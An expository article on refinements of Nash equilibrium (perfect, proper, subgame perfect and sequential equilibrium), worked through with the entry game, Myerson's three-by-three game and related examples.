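# Refinements of Nash equilibrium: when they exist and when they rule anything out

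## What is a refinement of Nash equilibrium?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and some make poor predictions. A refinement is a rule for discarding the poor ones. Reinhard Selten, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize with Nash, opened this line of work in 1965, and it is still active. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, give the multiplicity of equilibria as the reason for studying refinements.

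### Normal form and Nash equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. All players choose at once. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over her pure strategies, and payoffs are then expected values. The probabilities can describe a player's deliberate randomizing, but *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) emphasizes another reading, in which they express the other players' uncertainty about what she will do.

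A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player. A player's strategy is a best response to a profile if no other strategy would earn her more against the others' strategies in that profile. The best-response correspondence B maps each profile s to the set B(s) of all profiles in which every player plays a best response to s. B(s) is a set because a player can have several best responses, in which case every mixture of them is also a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of B, that is, a profile s that belongs to B(s).

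Hillas and Kohlberg give a small example. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one player would gain by switching strategies, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If player 2 plays Left with probability y, Top earns 2y and Bottom earns 1 − y, so player 1 is willing to mix only at y = 1/3. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must play Top with probability 1/2. These probabilities give the game's only equilibrium.

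Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though it may be in mixed strategies. Nash (1950) proved this in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which David Gale had suggested to him. The theorem guarantees that a correspondence from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point if its values are non-empty and convex and its graph is closed. The mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game form such a set. The best responses to any profile form a non-empty convex set, and the graph of the best-response correspondence B is closed because expected payoffs are continuous. So B has a fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium.

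### The entry game

An extensive form is a game written as a tree, which shows the order of events that a normal form leaves out. Each node belongs to a player (or to chance), the branches are the available moves, and the endpoints carry the payoffs. The tree also groups the nodes that a player cannot tell apart when she has to move. A strategy names a move at every point where the player might have to act, including points that play never reaches. Listing all the players' strategies with their payoffs converts the tree into a normal form.

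A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which leaves both with 0, or acquiesces, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) uses a tree with these payoffs as a version of Selten's 1965 example. The tree has three endpoints, but its normal form has four cells.

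| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

To find all the equilibria, let p be the probability that the entrant enters and q the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. The incumbent's expected payoff is higher by p if it plans to acquiesce than if it plans to fight, since the two plans differ only if entry occurs. There are therefore two cases, p > 0 and p = 0.

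- If p > 0, the incumbent's only best response is to acquiesce, so q = 0. Entering then earns 3 against 1 for staying out, so p = 1. This gives the equilibrium (enter, acquiesce).
- If p = 0, the incumbent is indifferent and any q is a best response. Entering would earn the entrant 3(1 − q), and staying out earns 1, so the entrant is content to stay out exactly when q ≥ 2/3.

The Nash equilibria are therefore the point (enter, acquiesce) and the segment of profiles in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with probability at least 2/3.

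The equilibria on the segment are the suspicious ones. The entrant stays out for fear of a fight, but an incumbent who faced entry would lose by fighting. The incumbent can plan to fight without lowering its payoff only because the entrant never enters. Hillas and Kohlberg credit Selten with the general insight that "irrational assessments by two different players might each make the other look rational".

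### Some vocabulary, applied to the example

An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is her only best response. (Enter, acquiesce) is strict, and no equilibrium on the segment is. A strict equilibrium is always in pure strategies, so the Top/Bottom game above has no strict equilibrium.

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Acquiescing weakly dominates fighting because the two do equally well if the entrant stays out, and acquiescing does better if the entrant enters. Every equilibrium on the segment gives fighting, the weakly dominated strategy, a probability of at least 2/3.

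A component is a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria. The entry game has two, the point and the segment. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1986 that every finite game has finitely many components.

A statement about games is generic if it holds for all payoffs except a set of measure zero, so whether it is generic depends on which payoffs can vary. First, suppose the four cells of the table can vary separately. If the incumbent's payoff in the cell (stay out, fight) rises from 3 to 3 + ε, the segment of equilibria breaks up, leaving three: (enter, acquiesce), (stay out, fight), and a mixed equilibrium in which the entrant enters with probability ε/(1 + ε) and the incumbent fights with probability 2/3. If that payoff falls slightly instead, acquiescing is strictly better whatever the entrant does, so only (enter, acquiesce) survives. In both cases the number of equilibria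 is finite and odd. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that this is true for generic normal-form payoffs.

Changing the payoffs at the tree's three endpoints never breaks the tie between the two stay-out cells, because both cells come from the same endpoint. The segment survives every small change, so the game still has infinitely many equilibria. The number of outcomes, meaning probability distributions over the endpoints, stays finite. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that trees with generic payoffs have finitely many equilibrium outcomes. The entry game has two, staying out and entry followed by acquiescence. As van Damme points out, the theorem on odd numbers therefore fails for trees.

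A game is a potential game if some function Φ on the pure-strategy profiles changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A profile that maximizes Φ must be a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that raised the deviator's payoff would also raise Φ. Every potential game therefore has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The entry game does not quite meet this definition, but it has an ordinal potential, a function that only has to move in the same direction as the deviator's payoff. One such function is 0 in both stay-out cells, −1 at (enter, fight) and 2 at (enter, acquiesce).

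### The definition of a refinement

A refinement on a class of games, such as all finite normal-form games, is a map φ that assigns to each game G in the class a solution drawn from its Nash equilibria. The literature uses two forms of this definition.

In the first form, the solutions are points, so φ(G) is a subset of the Nash equilibria of G. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, call a map from games to sets of profiles total if its value is never empty. Definitions of a refinement differ on whether they require this. Van Damme's chapter requires a non-empty set for every game, while *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (2025) allows an empty one. It is more useful to treat non-emptiness as a separate property, because some natural rules give the empty set in some games.

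In the second form, each solution is a set of equilibria. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, define φ(G) as a non-empty collection of closed, connected subsets of the Nash equilibria of G. In the entry game, the point (enter, acquiesce) could be one solution and the whole segment another. The profiles with q between 0.8 and 1 would also qualify, but no set containing both entry and staying out would, because those equilibria lie in separate components. Connectedness ensures that each solution predicts a single outcome, since with generic tree payoffs there are finitely many equilibrium outcomes and all the equilibria in a connected set share one.

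A set of equilibria can be a reasonable answer because its members may differ only in details that don't affect behaviour. In the entry game, staying out is optimal for the entrant as long as it believes the probability of a fight is at least 2/3. Strategically stable sets, the best-known refinement of this form, leave such details open. A point-valued refinement also fits this form if we treat each equilibrium it selects as a set with one member.

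### Non-empty and strictly smaller

A refinement is non-empty on a class of games if it leaves at least one solution in every game of the class. The rule "keep only the strict equilibria" gives a sharp and sensible answer in the entry game but leaves nothing in the Top/Bottom game, so it is not non-empty on the class of finite games. Whether a rule is non-empty can depend on the class. The rule "keep only the pure equilibria" also leaves nothing in the Top/Bottom game, but it is non-empty on the class of potential games.

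A refinement is strictly smaller than the equilibrium set if it removes at least one Nash equilibrium in at least one game. For a set-valued refinement, this means that some equilibrium belongs to none of the solutions. This is a weak condition, and people who say that a refinement "has bite" often mean something stronger.

A refinement may rule out an equilibrium in some game only because of a coincidence in the payoffs. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by moving alone, but it uses weakly dominated strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues use a two-by-two game of this kind to show what perfect equilibrium, Selten's refinement based on small mistakes, can exclude. They rightly call the example "brittle", since raising the payoff from the second equilibrium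 slightly above 0 makes it strict, while lowering it slightly means it is no longer an equilibrium.

Removing an equilibrium in almost every game is a much stronger requirement, and no non-empty refinement can meet it on the class of all finite games. The Top/Bottom game has a single equilibrium, and so does every game with nearly the same payoffs. These games form a set of positive measure, and a non-empty refinement cannot remove an equilibrium from any of them. The requirement makes sense only for a narrower class, such as games with several equilibria.

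A refinement can also remove many equilibria without changing the outcome. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a tree in which player 1 can end the game with 3 for each player or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can then end it with 1 each or hand the move back, in which case player 1 chooses between 0 each and 2 each. Player 1 takes the 3 in every Nash equilibrium, whatever player 2 plans to do. Requiring optimal play at every node leaves player 2 only the plan of handing the move back. This removes infinitely many equilibria, but the prediction is still 3 each. In the entry game, by contrast, discarding the segment changes the prediction from the entrant either entering or staying out to the entrant entering.

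### Why the two properties are not enough

A rule that picks one Nash equilibrium from each finite game, by any method, is non-empty because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one. It is also strictly smaller than Nash equilibrium, because the entry game has infinitely many equilibria and the rule keeps only one. But that one could be the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight for certain, which is about the worst choice available.

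It is therefore easy to write a rule that selects a non-empty, strictly smaller set of equilibria, and these two properties matter only when the rule has some independent reason behind it. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) is a classic case. It defines proper equilibrium as a limit of play in which worse mistakes are far less likely than milder ones, and proves that every game has at least one. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but one example shows that neither converse holds. The result is interesting because the definition starts from an idea about how people make mistakes.

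The harder question is which further properties a refinement can have at the same time. One might want it never to select weakly dominated strategies, to require sensible plans at unreached nodes, or to treat two descriptions of the same situation alike. Some of these wishes conflict. Brandl and Brandt prove a particularly sweeping result for point-valued rules on normal-form games, using three modest-looking axioms:

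- A pure strategy that is strictly better than all the player's others, whatever the opponents do, gets positive probability.
- Adding or deleting an exact duplicate of a strategy changes nothing except how the player divides probability among the copies.
- A profile that the rule selects in two games with the same strategies is also selected in every weighted average of them. This is averaging consistency.

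The only non-empty rule that satisfies all three axioms is the one that returns every Nash equilibrium. So any non-empty refinement that removes even one equilibrium in one game must violate at least one axiom. Perfect equilibrium, for example, violates averaging consistency (*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, 2025). Whether that is a serious drawback depends on how much one cares about the axiom.

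### Refinement and selection

Refinement is easy to confuse with equilibrium selection, which aims to narrow the prediction to a single equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg separate the two with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Bottom, Right) is a strict equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to stick to it loses by deviating, although most people would expect the players to choose (Top, Left). Hillas and Kohlberg accept that (Bottom, Right) is unintuitive but insist that it is self-enforcing, and they think a refinement should not remove it. They distinguish refinement, which "sees a problem with some of the equilibrium points", from selection, where the problem is that there are several.

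Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, separates three questions about agreements among players who cannot sign contracts: which agreements are self-enforcing, how players come to reach one, and which one they will probably reach. Refinements address the first question, and theories of selection, such as Harsanyi and Selten's (1988), address the third. Van Damme treats the first question separately because the other two seem to depend on its answer.

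The formal definition does not make this distinction. In the game above the two players always receive the same payoff, so that payoff is a potential, and the rule "keep the maximizers of the potential" selects only (Top, Left). Van Damme's later chapter calls the set of potential maximizers a well-defined refinement, and it is one, because the rule maps each potential game to a subset of its equilibria. But the rule discards an equilibrium that Hillas and Kohlberg regard as perfectly self-enforcing, so by their standard it is selection. They also expect selection to remain necessary, because many games will still have several equilibria however the question of self-enforcement is resolved.

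## How do small mistakes rule out equilibria?

In the entry game, the incumbent can plan to fight without lowering its payoff because it is sure that the entrant will stay out. Selten removed that certainty in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). If the entrant sometimes enters by accident, the incumbent expects a lower payoff from planning to fight than from planning to acquiesce, so it will plan to acquiesce.

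Selten wrote, "There cannot be any mistakes if the players are absolutely rational". He proposed studying slightly imperfect players and treating full rationality as the limit when the imperfection vanishes. He stated the definition for game trees, but it is simplest in the normal form.

### Perfect equilibrium

In a perturbed game, each player i makes a mistake with a small probability ε_i > 0, independently of the other players. When she does, she plays a completely mixed strategy σ_i, which gives every pure strategy positive probability. If she intends to play s_i, she actually plays (1 − ε_i)s_i + ε_iσ_i. A profile of intentions is an equilibrium of the perturbed game if each player's intention is a best response to what the others actually play. A player can ignore her own mistakes when she chooses, because her intention doesn't affect ε_i or σ_i.

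A profile s is a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of perturbed games, with mistake probabilities going to zero, has equilibria that converge to s. Sandholm (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory and Information Economics*, points out that perfection requires only one such sequence, while strategic stability requires robustness to all small mistakes.

In the entry game, suppose that each player errs with probability ε and then picks either strategy with probability 1/2. The entrant now enters with probability at least ε/2, so the incumbent strictly prefers to acquiesce. The incumbent fights only by mistake, with probability ε/2, so entering earns the entrant 3(1 − ε/2), more than the 1 it gets from staying out. The only equilibrium of the perturbed game is (enter, acquiesce). Other small mistakes lead to the same result, so this is the game's only perfect equilibrium, and perfection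 rules out the whole segment of equilibria in which the entrant stays out.

An equivalent definition is easier to use. A profile s is perfect if and only if s is a best response to every profile in some sequence of completely mixed profiles that converges to s. Perfect equilibria meet this condition because we can use the sequence of profiles that the players actually play in the perturbed games. Any pure strategy that s uses must eventually have positive probability in the players' intentions, so it is a best response to actual play, and so is any mixture of such strategies. Conversely, a completely mixed profile close to s is the same as an intention to play s combined with a small mistake.

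Weibull (2013) notes in *Finite games in normal form, part II* that strict equilibria and completely mixed equilibria are always perfect. In a strict equilibrium, each player's only best response remains best when the others' play changes slightly. A completely mixed equilibrium already gives every strategy positive probability, so the sequence of play with small mistakes can repeat the equilibrium itself.

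### Why every finite game has one

The existence proof applies the fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem to each perturbed game and then takes a limit.

1. Fix the mistake probabilities and the strategies σ_i. Map each profile of intentions to the set of all profiles in which every player's intention is a best response to the others' actual play.
2. The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold for the same reasons as in Nash's proof, since each player's payoff is still continuous and still linear in her own intention. The map therefore has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium of the perturbed game.
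3. Let the mistake probabilities shrink to zero and choose an equilibrium of each perturbed game. Because the set of profiles is compact, some subsequence of these equilibria converges. Its limit is perfect by definition.
4. The limit is also a Nash equilibrium. In each perturbed game, no strategy does better than the intended one against actual play. Actual play converges to the same limit as the intentions, and by continuity the inequality still holds there.

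### Perfect equilibrium and weakly dominated strategies

A perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy. A completely mixed profile gives positive probability to every combination of the opponents' strategies, including those against which the dominating strategy does better, so the dominated strategy earns strictly less and can't be a best response to that profile. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that perfection in game trees doesn't rule out weakly dominated strategies.

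With two players the converse also holds, so every Nash equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect. Van Damme attributes this to the separating hyperplane theorem. Suppose that (s_1, s_2) is an equilibrium and nothing weakly dominates s_1. Each alternative strategy t has a list of numbers showing how much more t earns than s_1 against each of player 2's pure strategies. These lists form a convex polytope. No list is non-negative throughout and positive somewhere, since t would then weakly dominate s_1. By the theorem, there are therefore strictly positive weights, one for each of player 2's pure strategies, under which no list has a positive weighted sum. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a completely mixed strategy w for player 2, and s_1 is a best response to w.

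Since s_1 is a best response to both s_2 and w, it is a best response to any mixture of them. The mixtures that put weight 1/k on w are completely mixed and converge to s_2 as k grows. The same construction works for player 2, so the equilibrium is perfect.

This fails with three players, because the weights now apply to combinations of the other two players' strategies. These weights may correspond to mistakes that tend to happen together, whereas perfect equilibrium allows only independent mistakes. Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose between Good, which earns 1, and Bad, which earns 0, whatever anyone else does. Player 1 chooses between Safe, which always earns 0, and Risky, which earns 0 if both others choose Good, −1 if exactly one chooses Bad, and +1 if both do.

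The profile (Risky, Good, Good) is a Nash equilibrium, and Safe does not dominate Risky because Risky does better when both others choose Bad. But if players 2 and 3 slip independently with probability ε each, Risky earns ε² − 2ε(1 − ε) = −2ε + 3ε², which is negative for small ε. It is also negative when the two probabilities are small but unequal, so the equilibrium is not perfect. The equilibrium would survive if a double slip were more likely than a single one. Whether mistakes should be independent depends partly on the application, and van Damme reports criticism of Selten's assumption that they are.

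In infinite games, a refinement that excludes weakly dominated strategies may have no solution. Van Damme gives an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1/2, payoffs are continuous, and a player's best response is always half of the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But 0 is weakly dominated, because it always earns 0, while a positive number never earns less and sometimes earns more. Any refinement that has a solution in this game must therefore allow a weakly dominated strategy. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) extends Selten's concept to infinite games and proves existence when strategy sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are continuous, a class that includes this example.

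### Myerson's game

Perfect equilibrium allows any mistakes at all, as long as they are small. Myerson showed with a three-by-three game that this is too generous.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Let the column player choose L, C and R with probabilities l, c and r. The row player's expected payoffs are

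- T: l − 9r
- M: −7r
- B: −9l − 7c − 7r

M beats B by 9l + 7c, which is positive unless r = 1. So B is a best response only if the column player is certain to choose R, and by symmetry R is a best response only if the row player is certain to choose B. In equilibrium, the players either choose (B, R) for certain or never use B or R. In the second case, r = 0 and T beats M by l. If the column player then chooses L with positive probability, T is the only best response, which leads to (T, L). If the column player never chooses L, the equilibrium is (M, C). The game therefore has exactly three Nash equilibria, (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R), all pure.

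(T, L) is strict, so it is perfect. (B, R) is not, because M weakly dominates B and C weakly dominates R.

Whether (M, C) is perfect depends on how M compares with T. T beats M by l − 2r, so the row player is willing to play M only if r ≥ l/2, that is, if the column player is at least half as likely to choose R by mistake as L. The definition of perfect equilibrium allows this. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, takes l = r = ε, which gives payoffs of −8ε for T, −7ε for M and −7 − 2ε for B. M is the best response, and by symmetry so is C, so (M, C) is perfect. Harsanyi and Selten's uniformly perfect equilibrium, which assumes that all mistakes are equally likely, does not exclude it either.

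(M, C) survives only if the column player chooses R by mistake at least half as often as L. This condition is questionable because, against M, she loses nothing by choosing L instead of C but loses 7 by choosing R.

### Proper equilibrium

Myerson argued that players try harder to avoid mistakes that lower their payoffs more, and so make them much less often. He called a completely mixed profile ε-proper if, whenever a player's pure strategy a earns less than her pure strategy b against the profile, she plays a with at most ε times the probability of b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero.

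Perfect equilibrium can be defined in a similar way. A completely mixed profile is ε-perfect if every pure strategy that is not a best response has probability at most ε, and the perfect equilibria are the limits of such profiles as ε goes to zero. The bound is the same for every inferior strategy, however bad it is. Every ε-proper profile is ε-perfect, so every proper equilibrium is perfect.

(M, C) is not proper. In an ε-proper profile close to it, the column player would earn about −7 from R and about 0 from L, so r ≤ εl. If ε is below 1/2, r is less than l/2, and T earns the row player more than M. The probability of M is then at most ε times that of T, which contradicts M being almost certain. (T, L) is strict and therefore proper, which leaves it as the only proper equilibrium of the game.

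Kakutani's theorem does not apply directly to the completely mixed strategies, because they do not form a closed set. The proof that every finite game has a proper equilibrium therefore imposes a positive minimum probability on each pure strategy.

1. Fix ε between 0 and 1. Restrict a player who has m pure strategies to mixed strategies that give each of them probability at least ε^m/m. This set is compact and convex.
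2. Map each profile s to the restricted strategies that satisfy the ε-proper inequalities, with payoffs calculated against s. The inequalities are linear, so the values of the map are convex.
3. The values are also non-empty. Give each pure strategy the weight ε^k, where k is the number of the player's pure strategies that earn strictly more than it, and divide by the sum of the weights. If a earns less than b, then at least one more strategy lies above a than above b, so a has at most ε times the probability of b. The smallest weight is at least ε^(m−1) and the sum is at most m, so the minimum probability is respected.
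4. The graph is closed, because a strategy that earns strictly less than another against s also does so against every profile near s. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, which is an ε-proper profile.
5. Let ε go to zero. By compactness, some sequence of these profiles converges, and its limit is a proper equilibrium.

Myerson's original proof also used Kakutani's theorem, and *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* gives another proof based on Brouwer's.

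Properness has an especially simple meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player may have several safe strategies, meaning ones that guarantee her the best worst-case payoff. According to van Damme, such a game has essentially one proper equilibrium, and a procedure that Melvin Dresher proposed in 1961 finds it. In this procedure, each player chooses a safe strategy that cautiously exploits the opponent's possible mistakes.

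The assumption about mistakes is still strong. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so a mistake that loses a player 7.01 has to be vastly rarer than one that loses 7. Myerson's point about effort makes it plausible that worse mistakes are rarer, but it hardly makes it plausible that a difference of 0.01 has such a large effect.

### Adding dominated strategies

Myerson's game also illustrates the main objection to perfect equilibrium, which is that adding strategies neither player has any reason to use can make another equilibrium perfect. Without B and R, the game is the "brittle" two-by-two game of Anagnostides and colleagues, in which only (T, L) is perfect. When B and R are included, (M, C) is perfect too.

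(M, C) remains perfect even if B and R are strictly dominated, rather than weakly dominated and part of an equilibrium as they are here. If both payoffs at (B, R) are lowered from −7 to −8, M strictly dominates B and C strictly dominates R. The comparison between T and M does not involve that cell, so (M, C) is still perfect. The solution therefore depends on strictly dominated strategies, which should have no influence on it.

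The problem affects the entry game as well. Weibull adds to a version of it a "dumb" strategy with which the entrant shoots itself in the foot. With the payoffs used here:

| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Blunder | −4, 1 | −4, 0 |

Staying out strictly dominates blundering. But the incumbent does better by 1 if it fights a blunder rather than acquiescing, and better by 1 if it acquiesces to entry rather than fighting. If the entrant is at least as likely to blunder as to enter by mistake, fighting is a best response for the incumbent, so (stay out, fight) is perfect. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the incumbent is indifferent, so every equilibrium on the old segment is perfect.

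Properness removes this segment of equilibria. When the incumbent is likely to fight, entering earns the entrant about 0 and blundering earns −4, so properness requires the blunder to be far rarer than entry. The incumbent therefore prefers to acquiesce. Van Damme lists sensitivity to strictly dominated strategies among the defects of perfect equilibrium that Myerson meant properness to repair.

The repair is incomplete. Van Damme describes a game in which player 1 can either take a sure payoff of 2 or play a coordination game in which the two players prefer different outcomes. A version with simple numbers is:

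| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| In and X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In and Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

(Out, Y) is a proper equilibrium. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose Y, "In and Y" gives player 1 about 1 less than staying out, and "In and X" gives about 2 less. The mistake with the smaller loss is more likely, so player 2 is right to choose Y.

Yet "In and Y" is strictly dominated, because it never earns more than 1 and Out always earns 2. Once it is deleted, X weakly dominates Y for player 2, and the only perfect equilibrium is the one in which player 1 goes in and both choose X. In this game, properness is the refinement that depends on a strictly dominated strategy. It ranks mistakes by how much player 1 loses when player 2 is expected to choose Y, which leaves out that a player who gave up a sure 2 was presumably hoping for 3.

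### Beliefs and payoff uncertainty

The mistakes need not be literal, since Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) characterize both perfect and proper equilibrium in terms of players' beliefs. A player has a main belief about what the others will do and further beliefs that she treats as infinitely less likely and uses only to break ties. At (M, C) in Myerson's game, the row player's main belief is that the column player will choose C, which leaves T and M tied at 0. She then turns to her second belief, under which M does at least as well as T only if R is at least half as likely as L. Properness rules that out by requiring R to be infinitely less likely than L.

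Small doubts about payoffs can bring back equilibria that mistakes remove. Van Damme shows this with a game much like the entry game. Suppose that, with a tiny probability, a fight would give each firm 2 instead of 0, and only the entrant knows whether it would. Suppose also that the entrant enters only in this unusual case and the incumbent fights any entry. The incumbent infers from entry that the case is unusual, so fighting earns it 2, compared with 1 for not fighting. In the ordinary case, the entrant would get 0 from entering, so it stays out. Each player strictly prefers its strategy however small the probability of the unusual case, and as that probability goes to zero, the strategies approach (stay out, fight).

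The incumbent reacts differently because entry now suggests that the payoffs are unusual, which gives it a good reason to fight. If the entrant had entered by mistake, the incumbent would learn nothing about the payoffs and would do best to acquiesce. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine proved in 1988 that this kind of uncertainty can justify every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, provided that one player may know more about another's payoffs than that other player does. Van Damme concludes that refinements may be inappropriate if the game leaves out something the players take into account.

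## How do refinements treat moves that equilibrium play never reaches?

In 1965, ten years before he introduced mistakes, Selten proposed a more direct way to remove the equilibria in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight. He applied the equilibrium condition to every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, including the parts that equilibrium play never reaches. Each player must then be willing to carry out their plan in any of these parts if play reaches it.

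### Subgame perfection

A player's information sets are the groups of nodes she can't tell apart. A subgame starts at a node that the player to move can identify, and contains everything after it. It can't include only part of an information set, since a player could then be unsure whether play was inside the subgame. The whole game is a subgame of itself. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

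In the entry game, the incumbent's move after entry is a one-player subgame. The incumbent gets 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, so the subgame's only equilibrium is to acquiesce. Replacing the subgame with the resulting payoffs (3, 1) leaves the entrant to choose between 3 from entering and 1 from staying out, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is (enter, acquiesce).

Backward induction starts with the smallest subgames of a finite tree, replaces each with the payoffs of one of its equilibria, and continues towards the root. By Nash's theorem, there is an equilibrium at every step, so every finite tree has a subgame perfect equilibrium. If players always know where they are in the tree, the result is in pure strategies, and it is unique for generic tree payoffs.

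Subgame perfection depends heavily on what players can observe, as van Damme shows with a pair of games. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go in and play a two-by-two game. Here is a version of it with one payoff filled in:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In and Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| In and Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Suppose first that player 2 learns whether player 1 has gone in. The two-by-two game is then a subgame. Its only equilibrium is (Top, Left), because Top strictly dominates Bottom and Left is player 2's best response to Top. Player 1 therefore expects 3 from going in, and she does so in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

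Now suppose that player 2 must choose without learning whether player 1 has gone in. The only subgame is then the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including (Out, Right). Yet player 2's choice affects payoffs only if player 1 has gone in, so she can decide in advance what to do in that case. It is hard to see why being told that player 1 has gone in should change her decision.

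Allowing for mistakes doesn't always solve the problem. Slips to the strictly dominated "In and Bottom" make (Out, Right) a perfect equilibrium, as the blunder did for (stay out, fight) in the entry game. Properness again rules out the equilibrium.

### Sequential equilibrium

Many game trees have no subgame except the whole game. Hillas and Kohlberg describe one that resembles the entry game, except that player 1 has two ways of entering and player 2 can't tell which she has used. Whichever way she enters, the same response gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and the other gives 0. No belief about how she entered could justify the worse response, but subgame perfection allows player 2 to threaten it.

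Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, dealt with this by making beliefs part of the solution. An assessment is a pair (σ, μ). The strategy profile σ gives probabilities for the moves at each information set, and μ gives, for each information set, the probability that the player on move attaches to each node in it. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that satisfies two conditions:

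- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy maximizes her expected payoff from then on, given her beliefs and the others' strategies.
- **Consistency.** Some sequence of completely mixed profiles σ^k converges to σ, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from σ^k converge to μ.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a node, conditional on its information set, as the probability of reaching the node divided by the probability of reaching the information set. The divisor may be zero in equilibrium, so the definition uses completely mixed profiles σ^k, under which it is always positive.

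Another game from Hillas and Kohlberg illustrates the calculation. Player 1 chooses Out, Middle or Bottom. If she chooses Out, the game ends. Otherwise player 2 moves without knowing whether she chose Middle or Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Middle | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the equilibrium (Out, Left), player 2 never moves. Let μ be the probability she would assign to Middle if she had to move. Left earns her 1 − μ and Right earns her μ, so Left is optimal if μ ≤ 1/2.

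When player 1's equilibrium choice is Out, every belief μ is consistent. If player 1 chooses Middle with probability 1/k² and Bottom with probability 1/k, then μ = (1/k²)/(1/k² + 1/k) = 1/(k + 1), which goes to 0 as k grows. Swapping the two probabilities gives a limit of 1, and other ratios give every value in between. (Out, Left) with μ = 0 is a sequential equilibrium. So is (Middle, Right), where equilibrium play reaches player 2 and Bayes' rule fixes μ at 1.

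Suppose player 1 instead decides in two steps, first choosing Out or In, and then, after In, choosing Middle or Bottom. Player 2 knows as much as before. At the second step Middle earns player 1 more than Bottom whatever player 2 does, so sequential rationality requires her to plan Middle. In any sequence of completely mixed strategies that converges to this plan, the probability of Bottom relative to Middle goes to zero, so consistency requires μ = 1. Player 2 therefore chooses Right, so player 1 expects 4 from In, and (Out, Left) is no longer a sequential equilibrium.

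Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens objected in 1986 that such a change to the tree is irrelevant to the players' strategic problem and should not affect the solution. Manea (2016), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, offers a partial defence. If players can slip at every move, the two trees differ, because a player who means to choose Out could slip to either alternative in the first tree, while in the second a slip takes her to In, where she can still choose Middle deliberately. The defence depends on taking mistakes literally, which many users of sequential equilibrium don't do.

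The split tree also shows what goes wrong without consistency. Applied work often uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a family of concepts that keep sequential rationality but restrict beliefs less. The weakest version applies Bayes' rule only at information sets that equilibrium play reaches. Player 2 may then believe that player 1 chose Bottom even though player 1's plan was Middle, so (Out, Left) survives. But (Middle, Right) is the only equilibrium of the subgame after In, so the weakest version doesn't even imply subgame perfection, as Wolitzky (2024) warns in *Lecture 2*.

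Consistency may be too strict. It derives all beliefs from one sequence of strategy profiles, so two players who see evidence of the same unexpected move must explain it the same way. Manea asks why they should agree about something that was not supposed to happen, and answers that equilibrium already assumes players agree about each other's strategies.

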